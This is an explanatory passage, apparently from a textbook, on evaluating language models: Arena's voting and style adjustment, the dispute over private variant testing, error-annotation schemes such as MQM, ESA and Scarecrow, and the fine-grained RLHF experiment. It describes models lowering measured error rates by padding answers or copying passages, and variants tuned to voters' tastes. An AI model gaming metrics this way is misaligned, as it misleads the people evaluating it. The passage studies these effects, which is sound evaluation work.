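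For a third task, avoiding harmful replies, Lee and colleagues had raters judge each answer separately as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them, because many answers were equally safe. The two preference-trained models clearly differed on this task, with raters judging 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless and 76% of RLHF's. The figure for SFT was 64%.

The researchers then read the summaries themselves. Many pairs were similar, but in some cases the RLHF model invented a plausible detail, such as saying the writer was 20 when the post gave no age. The RLAIF model sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the writer hadn't asked that. These different faults could have offset each other in an overall preference.

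To check, the researchers had raters rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote each summary. The models' scores did not differ significantly, but a sample this small would probably have revealed only a large difference. The patterns therefore remain a hypothesis about why the win rates were equal. The researchers learned which errors to count by reading the answers, but testing the hypothesis would require counting those errors in a larger sample.

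### Open voting on Arena

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the prompts and hired the raters. On Arena, a public website, visitors enter any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws a new pair, and votes cast when the names are visible don't count towards the rankings.

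Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and vote on the answers. This gives Arena a much wider range of prompts than a research team could write, and people judge answers to questions they wanted to ask. But anyone who visits the site can vote, and voters don't have to check facts. Surge AI, a company that sells human labelling, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge competes with Arena for customers, and its reviewers' opinions are also preferences, so the figure is weak evidence that the votes were wrong. It does suggest that paid reviewers and Arena's visitors can have quite different preferences.

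Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives public models roughly equal chances of selection, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. The rating calculation reweights the votes to correct for how often particular models meet, but this cannot make Arena's visitors representative of everyone who uses language models.

New sources of votes bring new biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026. The prompts in these were longer and harder, and more of them involved programming. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been using. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating calculation before it began counting these votes in May.

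#### Adjusting for style

Arena has used the same technique for style since August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended the Bradley–Terry model so that the outcome of a vote depends on how the answers look as well as on which models wrote them:

$$P(\text{left answer wins})=\sigma\big(\beta_{\text{left}}-\beta_{\text{right}}+\gamma\cdot z\big)$$

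Here $z$ contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, and $\gamma$ contains the weight of each. The program estimates $\gamma$ and the ratings $\beta$ together from the votes. It divides the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

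Length mattered far more than the other features. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models of the time, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues warn that the method rests on observation rather than an experiment. Explaining each step can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the adjustment may then remove credit the model deserved. Adjusted ratings estimate what voters would prefer if style were equal, not which answers they prefer as written.

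#### The dispute over private testing

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues, some of whom had submitted models from Cohere, argued that this practice distorted the leaderboard. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately in the month before the release of Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

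Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation in the simulation, and that this choice determined the size of the gain. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, separates real differences between variants from luck, which the simulation had combined. The operators regard finding a better variant as part of a benchmark's purpose, and say that later votes will correct the score of one that was only lucky.

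Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped. The 17-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 52.4%, well within the noise, but it moved the same model five places. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference of 38 points, with nine models between them.

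The argument about fresh votes is convincing on luck, but it doesn't address a second worry, that developers may select or train variants for the tastes of Arena's voters. More votes would confirm such a variant's lead without showing that it was better for anyone else. Meta's Llama 4 entry is the clearest example. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference. Arena then added the publicly released version separately.

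Access to Arena's data could make this kind of tailoring easier. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result didn't show that human votes would change. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across existing models may not hold once a developer trains for one of the two.

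The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, had publicly described anonymous tests with private results in March 2024. Arena promised in its reply that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow several variants at once, which suggests that the earlier wording had left this unclear. The current policy allows it, and marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and now shows the range of ranks that each model's margin of error allows, so readers can see when a difference of several places means little. Arena has not adopted the critics' main proposals, to publish every private score and set a fixed limit on the number of variants.

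#### Arena in 2026

The dispute did not reduce Arena's influence. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cited its rankings when they launched models, and that its only direct competitor, Yupp, had closed in March. Arena's annualised revenue from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses had reached $100 million. Some of the companies it ranks are therefore also its customers, which makes public data and published rating code more important.

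Arena also no longer measures models only by votes. In June 2026 it launched a separate leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, based on behaviour such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to repeat a request. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it launched AutoEvals in July, which ranks models using reward models trained on millions of past votes. These rankings need no new human judgements, but they depend on how well the reward models predict voters' preferences for answers from models those voters never saw.

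## Error categories and error rates

To find out what is wrong with a model's answers, and not only which answers people prefer, researchers give raters a list of error categories and ask them to mark every error they find. They then divide the number of errors by the amount of text to get an error rate. The choice of categories and divisor can change which model looks better.

### Designing an error category

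Raters can apply an error category consistently only if its definition makes clear what counts as an error, such as "repeats something the answer has already stated" rather than "poor quality". They also need a source to check against, such as a passage, the web or their own knowledge, because the same sentence can be an error when judged against one source but not another.

A statement is false if the source contradicts it, and unverifiable if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, separated the two when they asked crowd workers to mark errors in news paragraphs. Workers marked a claim "Encyclopedic" if they knew it was wrong and "Needs Google" if they would have had to look it up. Paragraphs from real news articles received more "Needs Google" marks than any model's. News reports contain many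 names, dates and figures, so a combined category could have penalised human writers for being specific.

Irrelevance is harder to define, because useful background also goes beyond the question. Someone who asks how to renew a passport will probably want to know about a current delay, but not about the history of passports. Raters can judge relevance by whether the information helps with the purpose behind the question, and they need examples of both relevant and irrelevant additions.

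Raters can't highlight an omission in the output because the words aren't there. In some translation studies they mark the missing part in the source text, and in others they mark the word "MISSING", which the software adds after every translation. Either way, they need something that shows what a complete answer contains.

The remaining choices concern how raters mark and count faults:

- **Text unit.** *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* used part-sentences for irrelevance, sentences for factual errors and whole answers for missing information, because raters seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended.
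- **Overlaps.** Dou and colleagues let raters mark the same words under several categories. In the translation data that *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) draws on, marked spans could not overlap, but they could begin in the middle of a word.
- **Severity.** A scale separates errors that mislead the reader from those that are merely noticeable. Without one, a wrong dose and a missing comma count equally.

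### Marking one answer

Suppose someone asks, "When is the town library open, and how do I get a card?" Raters check the answers against this notice: "The library is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Saturday. Residents can get a free card at the front desk if they bring proof of address." One model's answer has four sentences and eight clauses.

| Sentence | Clause | Text | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
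| 1 | 1 | The library opens at 9 a.m., | – |
| 1 | 2 | and it closes at 8 p.m. | False |
| 2 | 3 | It is open from Monday to Saturday, | – |
| 2 | 4 | and it is busiest at lunchtime. | Unverifiable |
| 3 | 5 | Residents can get a card at the front desk, | – |
| 3 | 6 | and the card is free. | – |
| 4 | 7 | Libraries have existed since ancient times, | Irrelevant |
| 4 | 8 | and many people enjoy reading. | Irrelevant |

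A rater highlights "8 p.m." as false, the remark about lunchtime as unverifiable, and the whole last sentence as irrelevant. The remark about lunchtime is relevant because it could help someone plan a visit. The rater also records one omission for the whole answer, the proof of address.

The notice does not support the last sentence either, but raters in this example do not check irrelevant text for truth. If they could mark that sentence as both irrelevant and unverifiable, the number of unverifiable clauses would rise from one to three.

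A clause or sentence then counts as containing an error if any part of a marked span falls inside it.

| Category | Spans | Clauses with the error | Sentences with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1 | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Unverifiable | 1 | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Irrelevance is twice as common as falsehood when errors are counted by clause, but the two are equally common when counted by sentence or by number of spans. The omission belongs to no clause, so it needs a separate count.

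### How the denominator changes the order

Suppose a second model gives only the first sentence of that answer: "The library opens at 9 a.m., and it closes at 8 p.m." For each answer, the table combines false and unverifiable statements into one count.

| Unsupported statements | Short answer (12 words) | Long answer (50 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer | 1 | 2 |
| Per clause | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
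| Per sentence | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Per 100 words | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The short answer is better when measured per answer but worse by the other three measures, even though the long answer contains the same false statement and adds an unsupported one. The long answer's useless last sentence lowers its rate of unsupported clauses from 33% (two of six) to 25%. A model can therefore lower its rate of false statements by padding its answers, so a rate per clause is hard to interpret without the rate of irrelevance and the length of the answers.

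The count per answer estimates how many errors a user will see, while the rate per clause estimates how likely any one statement is to be wrong. Omissions need a different denominator, such as the number of facts in a complete answer. The notice contains six such facts: the opening time, the closing time, the days, the place to get a card, its price and the proof required. The long answer omits one (17%) and the short answer omits four (67%).

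These choices matter when researchers compare an SFT model with a preference-trained one, because preference training often makes answers longer, as it did for the summaries Lee and colleagues studied.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

The most developed methods of marking errors come from machine translation, where raters can always check the output against a source text. The main scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of two European Union research projects between 2012 and 2018. It defines a large set of error types, and researchers pick the ones that suit their task.

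In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) chose five main categories of translation error: accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats. Accuracy errors include mistranslation, omission, untranslated text, and addition (information absent from the source). After a pilot run, they added "non-translation" for segments, usually one or a few sentences long, that were too garbled to mark error by error.

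Raters gave each error a severity. Major errors may confuse or mislead the reader, minor ones are noticeable but do not change the meaning, and neutral marks record personal preferences and carry no penalty. If one stretch of text had several errors, raters marked only the most severe. One rater's score for a segment is

$$S = 5M + m + 0.1\,p$$

where $M$ is the number of major errors, $m$ the number of minor errors other than punctuation, and $p$ the number of minor punctuation errors. A segment with one major mistranslation, two clumsy phrases and a misplaced quotation mark scores 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1, and lower is better. A non-translation scores 25. Raters marked at most five errors in a segment, so 25 was also the worst possible score.

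The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors on repeated samples of their data. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell translation systems apart. This statistical choice does not show that readers find a major error five times as harmful as a minor one.

The weights have a large effect on the result. In English-to-German translation, punctuation made up 20% of all errors, second only to mistranslation. But punctuation errors contributed less than 2% of the machine systems' average score because almost all of them were minor.

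#### Experts against the crowd

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-examine results from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked errors in ten sets of translations, some of them by humans. Three professionals marked each segment. To separate the effect of expertise from that of error marking, the researchers also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals rate the same segments from 0 to 6, without marking errors. The table shows where four of the ten English-to-German sets ranked.

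| Translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku, best machine system under MQM | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Human P was a deliberately free paraphrase of another human translation. Crowd workers seem to have preferred literal translations, which are easier to check. The disagreement was greater for Chinese to English, where WMT had used crowd workers who compared each translation with a reference. Their ranking correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. They rated only one human translation and ranked it last of nine, whereas MQM ranked both human translations ahead of every machine system.

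The study treats MQM as the standard, so a low correlation with it does not by itself prove the crowd wrong. A separate group of professionals using the simple scale produced almost the same ranking of systems as MQM, which is better evidence that the crowd was wrong. This result also suggests that the raters' expertise affected the ranking more than error marking did.

Error marking added detail about the systems' strengths and weaknesses. Tohoku made few accuracy errors but was average in fluency, while eTranslation was excellent in fluency but weaker in accuracy. The human translators made fewer errors than the machines in most categories but added more unsupported information, possibly to make the text read well.

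### Error span annotation

MQM is slow and needs trained raters. Its summed penalties also grow with the length of the text. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a segment with two major errors, which receives a 10-point penalty. If the same segment appears twice in a row, the penalty doubles, although the translation is no worse. The scoring rules of WMT (2025) set no limit on the total, so six major errors add up to 30 points, more than the fixed 25 for a segment left entirely untranslated.

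In error span annotation (ESA), raters mark each error as major or minor without assigning it a category. They then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100, with their marks still visible. This score replaces the sum of penalties, and marking the errors first is meant to make raters choose it more carefully.

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations. The typical rater spent 34 seconds on a segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. As a check, they replaced part of some translations with random words. Raters marked the nonsense 56% of the time under ESA and 76% under MQM, but the undamaged version scored higher 86% of the time under ESA and 78% under MQM. ESA raters therefore noticed some errors they did not mark, which makes ESA better suited to ranking systems than to estimating error rates.

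Absolute error rates can also vary greatly between groups of raters. Kocmi and colleagues' MQM raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's raters marked 3.37 in the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the raters. A new model's error rate can therefore be compared with its baseline's only if the same people marked both models' outputs under the same instructions.

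### Scarecrow and open-ended text

A news article or a story has no source text to check against. For such writing, Dou and colleagues built a scheme called Scarecrow. They started from linguistic analysis and from errors they had seen in machine-written text, then revised the list in pilot rounds where 30 crowd workers marked 60 paragraphs. It has ten categories in three groups:

- **Language errors:** grammar and usage, off-prompt, redundant, self-contradiction, incoherent
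- **Factual errors:** bad math, encyclopedic, commonsense
- **Reader issues:** technical jargon, needs Google

Reader issues are places where a reader would need outside help, not necessarily faults. Workers also chose one of three severity levels for each mark and wrote an explanation. Most marks pointed to real problems, but each worker found only a small share of them, so ten workers marked every paragraph. The data set contains about 41,000 marked spans in 1,300 paragraphs written by people, GPT-3 and three older models.

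The main measure was the share of tokens that each category covered. Counting spans instead changed how the models ranked on redundancy, self-contradiction and jargon. One long repetition can cover more tokens than several short ones but counts as only one span.

Scarecrow also shows that a low error rate in one category is not always a strength. GPT-2 Small, the weakest model, contradicted itself less than most of the others, and Dou and colleagues think this is because its text was too incoherent to contain a contradiction. The human-written paragraphs gave a baseline for how often raters mark errors in ordinary writing. The most common error marked in them was "off-prompt", which suggests that raters overused that label.

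### Use in 2025 and 2026

Translation researchers now use ESA for most large evaluations and MQM for a few. In 2025, professional raters judged 60 systems for WMT, using MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the rest. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 of the 15. The clear human lead that Freitag and colleagues found therefore no longer holds for many languages, although the texts, language pairs and marking scheme have also changed since then.

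WMT (2026) planned to collect its 2026 error spans with contrastive ESA, in which raters see several translations of a document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with English-to-Japanese translations. Raters took 53.7 seconds per segment when they saw three translations at once, compared with 77.8 when they saw one. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 17 points instead of 20. Raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may come from marking less, and error rates from the two formats are not directly comparable.

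Researchers still use MQM when they need error categories. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) report that Apple had professionals apply it to translated web pages in 70 language pairs, to test whether language models could do the same work. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied a similar scheme to benchmarks, where a translation error can make a question unfair to the model.

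In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of setting up the software. Their free tool, also called Pearmut, supports ESA, MQM and simpler ratings.

### Unforeseen faults and imposed weights

The main objection to error counts is that a fixed list covers only the faults its designers expected. Translation systems built on language models can now take instructions about tone or format, and WMT (2026) counts failure to follow them as an error, which Freitag and colleagues' list had no category for. Flattery, a common complaint about chatbots, fits none of Scarecrow's ten categories.

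Researchers can add an "other" category for errors missing from the list, as Freitag and colleagues did. Raters used it for only 0.5% of the errors they marked in English to German and 0.1% in Chinese to English. The list may have been nearly complete, or raters may seldom report errors that nobody has described to them. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of raters on WMT data from 2023, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.51 for marking overlapping text at all, 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.02 for "other". An "other" category can help researchers find errors to add to the list, but its rate is a poor measure of how often unlisted errors occur.

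ESA avoids the problem by letting raters mark anything they consider wrong, but the results do not show which kinds of error a system makes. Kocmi and colleagues respond that ESA is meant for evaluation rather than diagnosis, and that someone can still classify the marked spans later.

The other part of the objection is that a total error penalty depends on someone's choice of weights. In Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German results, the OPPO system had a total penalty of 2.25 and eTranslation had 2.33, so OPPO ranked higher. If fluency errors were weighted five times as heavily, the totals would be 3.38 and 3.34, and eTranslation would rank higher. A publisher whose editors check facts but have no time to polish sentences might well prefer those weights.

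Some evidence suggests that the usual severity weights are reasonable. ESA raters both mark errors and give an overall score, so Kocmi and colleagues could calculate which weights best reproduced the scores. The best weight for a major error was 4.8 times that for a minor one, close to the ratio of 5 in MQM. But this is an average over one group of raters and one language pair, and it concerns only severity, so it does not show how to weigh a false statement against an omission in a chatbot's answer.

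Asking raters for a separate overall score avoids fixed weights. In both of Kocmi and colleagues' ESA runs, these scores agreed better with WMT's earlier MQM scores than penalties calculated from the errors the same raters marked. But overall scores share a weakness with overall preferences, because each rater decides privately how much each fault matters.

Researchers can also report the error rate for each category separately and let readers decide how to weigh them. A model with fewer errors in every category has the lower weighted total under any positive weights. If each model is better in some categories, the same raters' overall preference at least shows how they weighed the differences.

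## An experiment that compared trained models error by error

An error count and an overall preference are most informative when the same raters give both for the same trained models. Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* to test fine-grained RLHF, which replaces the single reward model of ordinary RLHF with a separate one for each kind of error. The error marks also showed that ordinary preference training made answers more factual than the SFT model's but less relevant, which a win rate would not have shown.

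### The task and the four models

Each prompt included a question and the relevant Wikipedia passages, so raters could check every claim without searching the web. The questions came from ASQA, a collection of factual questions with more than one reasonable answer. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two answers, because Robert Borden left office that year and Arthur Meighen took over. A good reply needs some explanation, and the human-written answers average about 65 words. The experiment used 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

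All four models started from T5-large, a Google model with about 770 million parameters:

- **SFT** learned from human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions.
- **SFT-Full** learned from human-written answers to all 3,853.
- **Preference RLHF** started from the SFT model and trained against one reward model, which had learned from overall preferences.
- **Fine-grained RLHF** also started from the SFT model but trained against three reward models, one for each error category.

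The two RLHF models therefore shared a starting point, and the same workers gave feedback for both on the same 2,853 remaining training questions. For fine-grained RLHF, workers marked the errors in one SFT answer to each question. For preference RLHF, they compared four SFT answers in pairs, with ties allowed. Each task took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer took about 15. At those rates, either kind of feedback on all 2,853 questions takes about 285 hours, and writing the extra answers for SFT-Full takes about 713.

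These figures may overstate the saving, because workers saw the human-written answer to each question while they judged the model's. The researchers showed it to them so that they would interpret the questions as ASQA's writers had, and say that this kind of feedback should not normally need a reference answer. Without one, though, workers might have needed more time or agreed less often.

### How workers marked errors

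About 70 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, completed a five-question qualification test. The researchers reviewed the results by hand, chose 15 workers, and kept checking their work and giving them feedback during the project.

Workers highlighted each faulty span and gave it one of five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent. The researchers merged these labels into two categories, based on whether a rater needs the passages to detect the error. A third category covered missing information. For 300 questions, two workers each annotated the same answer. The agreement rates below come from those annotations and are not corrected for chance.

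| Error category | Text unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Clause | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The clauses came from splitting sentences at commas and semicolons. Only about 1% of the marked errors were incoherence, so the first category is almost entirely irrelevance and repetition. "Relevance errors" is therefore a fair short name for it.

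Background information counted as relevant only if the human-written answer also included it, so even a helpful remark missing from that answer was an irrelevance error. If a span had several faults, workers gave it only the label that came first in a fixed order, which began with irrelevance. A false statement in an irrelevant span was therefore labeled irrelevant but not false.

The SFT model made many errors. In the data for training the reward models, 48% of its clauses had a relevance error, even after the researchers discarded marks shorter than five words. About 32% of the sentences in the factual data had an error, and 75% of answers lacked information that the workers expected. Of the passage sentences containing that missing information, 31% contained part of the answer and the rest contained only background.

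### From error marks to a reward

The relevance model scores each clause −1 if it predicts an error and +1 otherwise. The factuality model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score with no fixed range, much like an ordinary reward model does.

Training the completeness model also relied on workers' corrections. After marking an answer, workers rewrote it to fix every error they had found. The researchers identified the passage sentences that each corrected answer drew on, then checked which sampled SFT answers drew on the same ones. The model learned to give higher scores to answers that matched better. Its training pairs thus came from this automatic comparison rather than from people judging which of two answers was more complete.

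The algorithm combines the three scores by giving each token of the answer a reward:

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbf{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}$$

Here $a_t$ is token $t$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $a_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. For error category $k$, the answer has $L_k$ text units, and unit $j$ ends at token $T_j^k$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(t=T_j^k)$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each reward model's score $R_k$ is added at the end of the clause, sentence or answer it rates. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model, applied at each token.

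A model might answer "The library opens at 9 a.m., and it closes at 8 p.m." when the library actually closes at 6 p.m. If the reward models judge this answer correctly, the model receives +0.3 at the comma for a relevant clause. At the end, it receives another +0.3 for relevance, −0.5 for the false sentence, and 0.3 times the completeness score. Preference RLHF would give only one reward, at the last token, which would not indicate whether the fault was in the opening time, the closing time or the missing details.

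The reward models often made mistakes. The relevance model was right about 69.6% of clauses and the factuality model about 77.8% of sentences. Always predicting "no error" would have been right for about 68% of the factuality model's training sentences, so its 77.8% is less impressive than it looks. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time.

The preference reward model agreed with the workers' choices 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. InstructGPT's reward models reached about 72%. Wu and colleagues think that overall comparisons of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective than judgements about one kind of fault. All the answers also came from one small model, so many pairs may have been hard to tell apart. Preference RLHF therefore had a weak signal to learn from, and a better reward model might have made it a stronger baseline.

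### What the raters found

For the human evaluation, the researchers picked 200 test questions at random and drew each model's answers from its three training runs. The group of workers who had annotated the training data marked relevance and factual errors in these answers the same way. They also compared the completeness of fine-grained RLHF's answers with that of each other model's answers.

Both error rates used clauses as the denominator. For factual errors, the researchers excluded clauses whose only fault was a relevance error, because workers had not checked those for truth.

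| Model | Factual errors | Relevance errors |
|---|---|---|
| Preference RLHF | Far fewer than SFT | More than SFT |
| Fine-grained RLHF | Fewer than SFT, SFT-Full and preference RLHF | Fewer than SFT and preference RLHF, but by little |

If workers had only chosen between preference RLHF and SFT overall, developers would have had no reason to suspect that preference RLHF's answers contained more useless text, even if it had clearly won.

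On the question about Canada, the SFT model wrongly gave Meighen's term as 1920 to 1926. The preference RLHF model gave the right dates, two short terms that ended in 1921 and 1926, but then added a sentence about the years Meighen led the Conservative Party. The fine-grained model gave only the correct dates. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their findings, so it doesn't show how common such cases were.

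#### Completeness

| Fine-grained RLHF compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.0% | 11.5% | 65.5% |
| SFT-Full | 22.0% | 17.0% | 61.0% |
| Preference RLHF | 19.5% | 9.5% | 71.0% |

Fine-grained RLHF won about twice as often as it lost against both SFT and preference RLHF. It beat SFT-Full on 44 questions and lost on 34, a difference that could easily be chance. Training SFT-Full on all the human-written answers may therefore have made its answers more complete, although workers judged them less factual than those of fine-grained RLHF.

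Workers did not compare preference RLHF directly with SFT on completeness, but the Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate. Excluding ties, fine-grained RLHF beat SFT at odds of 2.0 to 1 and beat preference RLHF at odds of 2.05 to 1. The predicted odds of preference RLHF beating SFT are thus 2.0/2.05, or almost even. The estimate is rough because there were so many ties, but it does not suggest that the extra text in preference RLHF's answers supplied what the SFT model had left out.

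#### Overall preference

Workers also compared the two RLHF models on overall quality. They preferred fine-grained RLHF on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other model on 49 (24.5%), with the rest tied. Chance could also explain this difference.

Fine-grained RLHF won only 55.5% of the overall comparisons that had a winner, a surprisingly narrow lead given that it made fewer factual and relevance errors and won 67% of the completeness comparisons that had a winner. Averages can hide variation between questions, so preference RLHF may often have given the better answer despite its higher error rates. Workers may also have cared about qualities outside the three categories, such as how well an answer read. Preference RLHF was trained on overall judgements from these same workers, which should have helped it in the overall comparison.

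### The automatic scores

The researchers also scored the models' answers to all 948 test questions with ROUGE and the three fine-grained reward models. For relevance and factuality, the table gives the share of clauses or sentences that the reward model predicted to be error-free. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
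| SFT | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| SFT-Full | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The four ROUGE scores lie within one point of each other, so word overlap barely reflected the differences that raters marked. The reward model scores differed more, but the fine-grained RLHF model was trained to maximise those scores, so its high scores are weak evidence that its answers are better.

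That objection does not apply to the comparison between SFT and preference RLHF, since neither was trained on these scores. From SFT to preference RLHF, the share of clauses with a predicted relevance error rose from 48.7% to 51.8%, while the share of sentences with a predicted factual error fell from 25.1% to 21.9%. These predictions matched the pattern that workers had found in the smaller sample. However, the reward models were trained on the same group of workers' judgments, so their predictions would reflect any unusual views those workers had about relevance.

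The automatic and human results agreed less on completeness. The reward model scored preference RLHF close to fine-grained RLHF and well above SFT. In the workers' choices, preference RLHF was about level with SFT, and SFT-Full came closest to fine-grained RLHF. A developer who relied on the completeness score would probably have overestimated how much preference training helped.

### Trading one error for another

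Fine-grained RLHF lets developers choose how much each type of error counts during training, as well as when they interpret the results. Wu and colleagues varied the relevance weight and kept the other two weights fixed.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.7 |
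| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.6 |

Raising the relevance weight made answers shorter and more relevant, but also less complete and less factual. The researchers read the answers to 30 questions and found this pattern for 24 questions.

The reward formula helps explain why. If the model pads its answer with a true but irrelevant sentence of two clauses copied from a passage, it gains 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice. Before the completeness score and drift penalty, the net reward for that sentence is +0.1 with a relevance weight of 0.2, −0.1 with a weight of 0.3, and −0.3 with a weight of 0.4.

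Copying also affects the factuality score directly. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in the direct answer to the question, where the model had invented something or picked the wrong name from a passage. Background sentences, which were often copied, were much less likely to be false. Adding more of them lowers the share of false sentences even if the direct answer is no more accurate. At a relevance weight of 0.4, which discourages such additions, the factuality score was only 1.1 points above the SFT model's, compared with 6.7 points at a weight of 0.3. Part of the improvement in factuality may therefore have come from adding background sentences.

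The human factual error rate resists the crudest form of this, because irrelevant clauses are not in its denominator. Relevant background still lowers it.

#### Removing a reward model

Wu and colleagues also trained versions without one of the three reward models and tested them on the development questions.

| Reward models used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | ROUGE | Average length |
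|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.7 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.8 |
| No relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.3 |
| No factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.1 |
| No completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.9 |

Without the relevance model, answers became almost twice as long because the model copied large parts of the passages. The completeness score was at its highest even though three quarters of the clauses were predicted to be irrelevant or repetitive, which illustrates why no single score should be the target.

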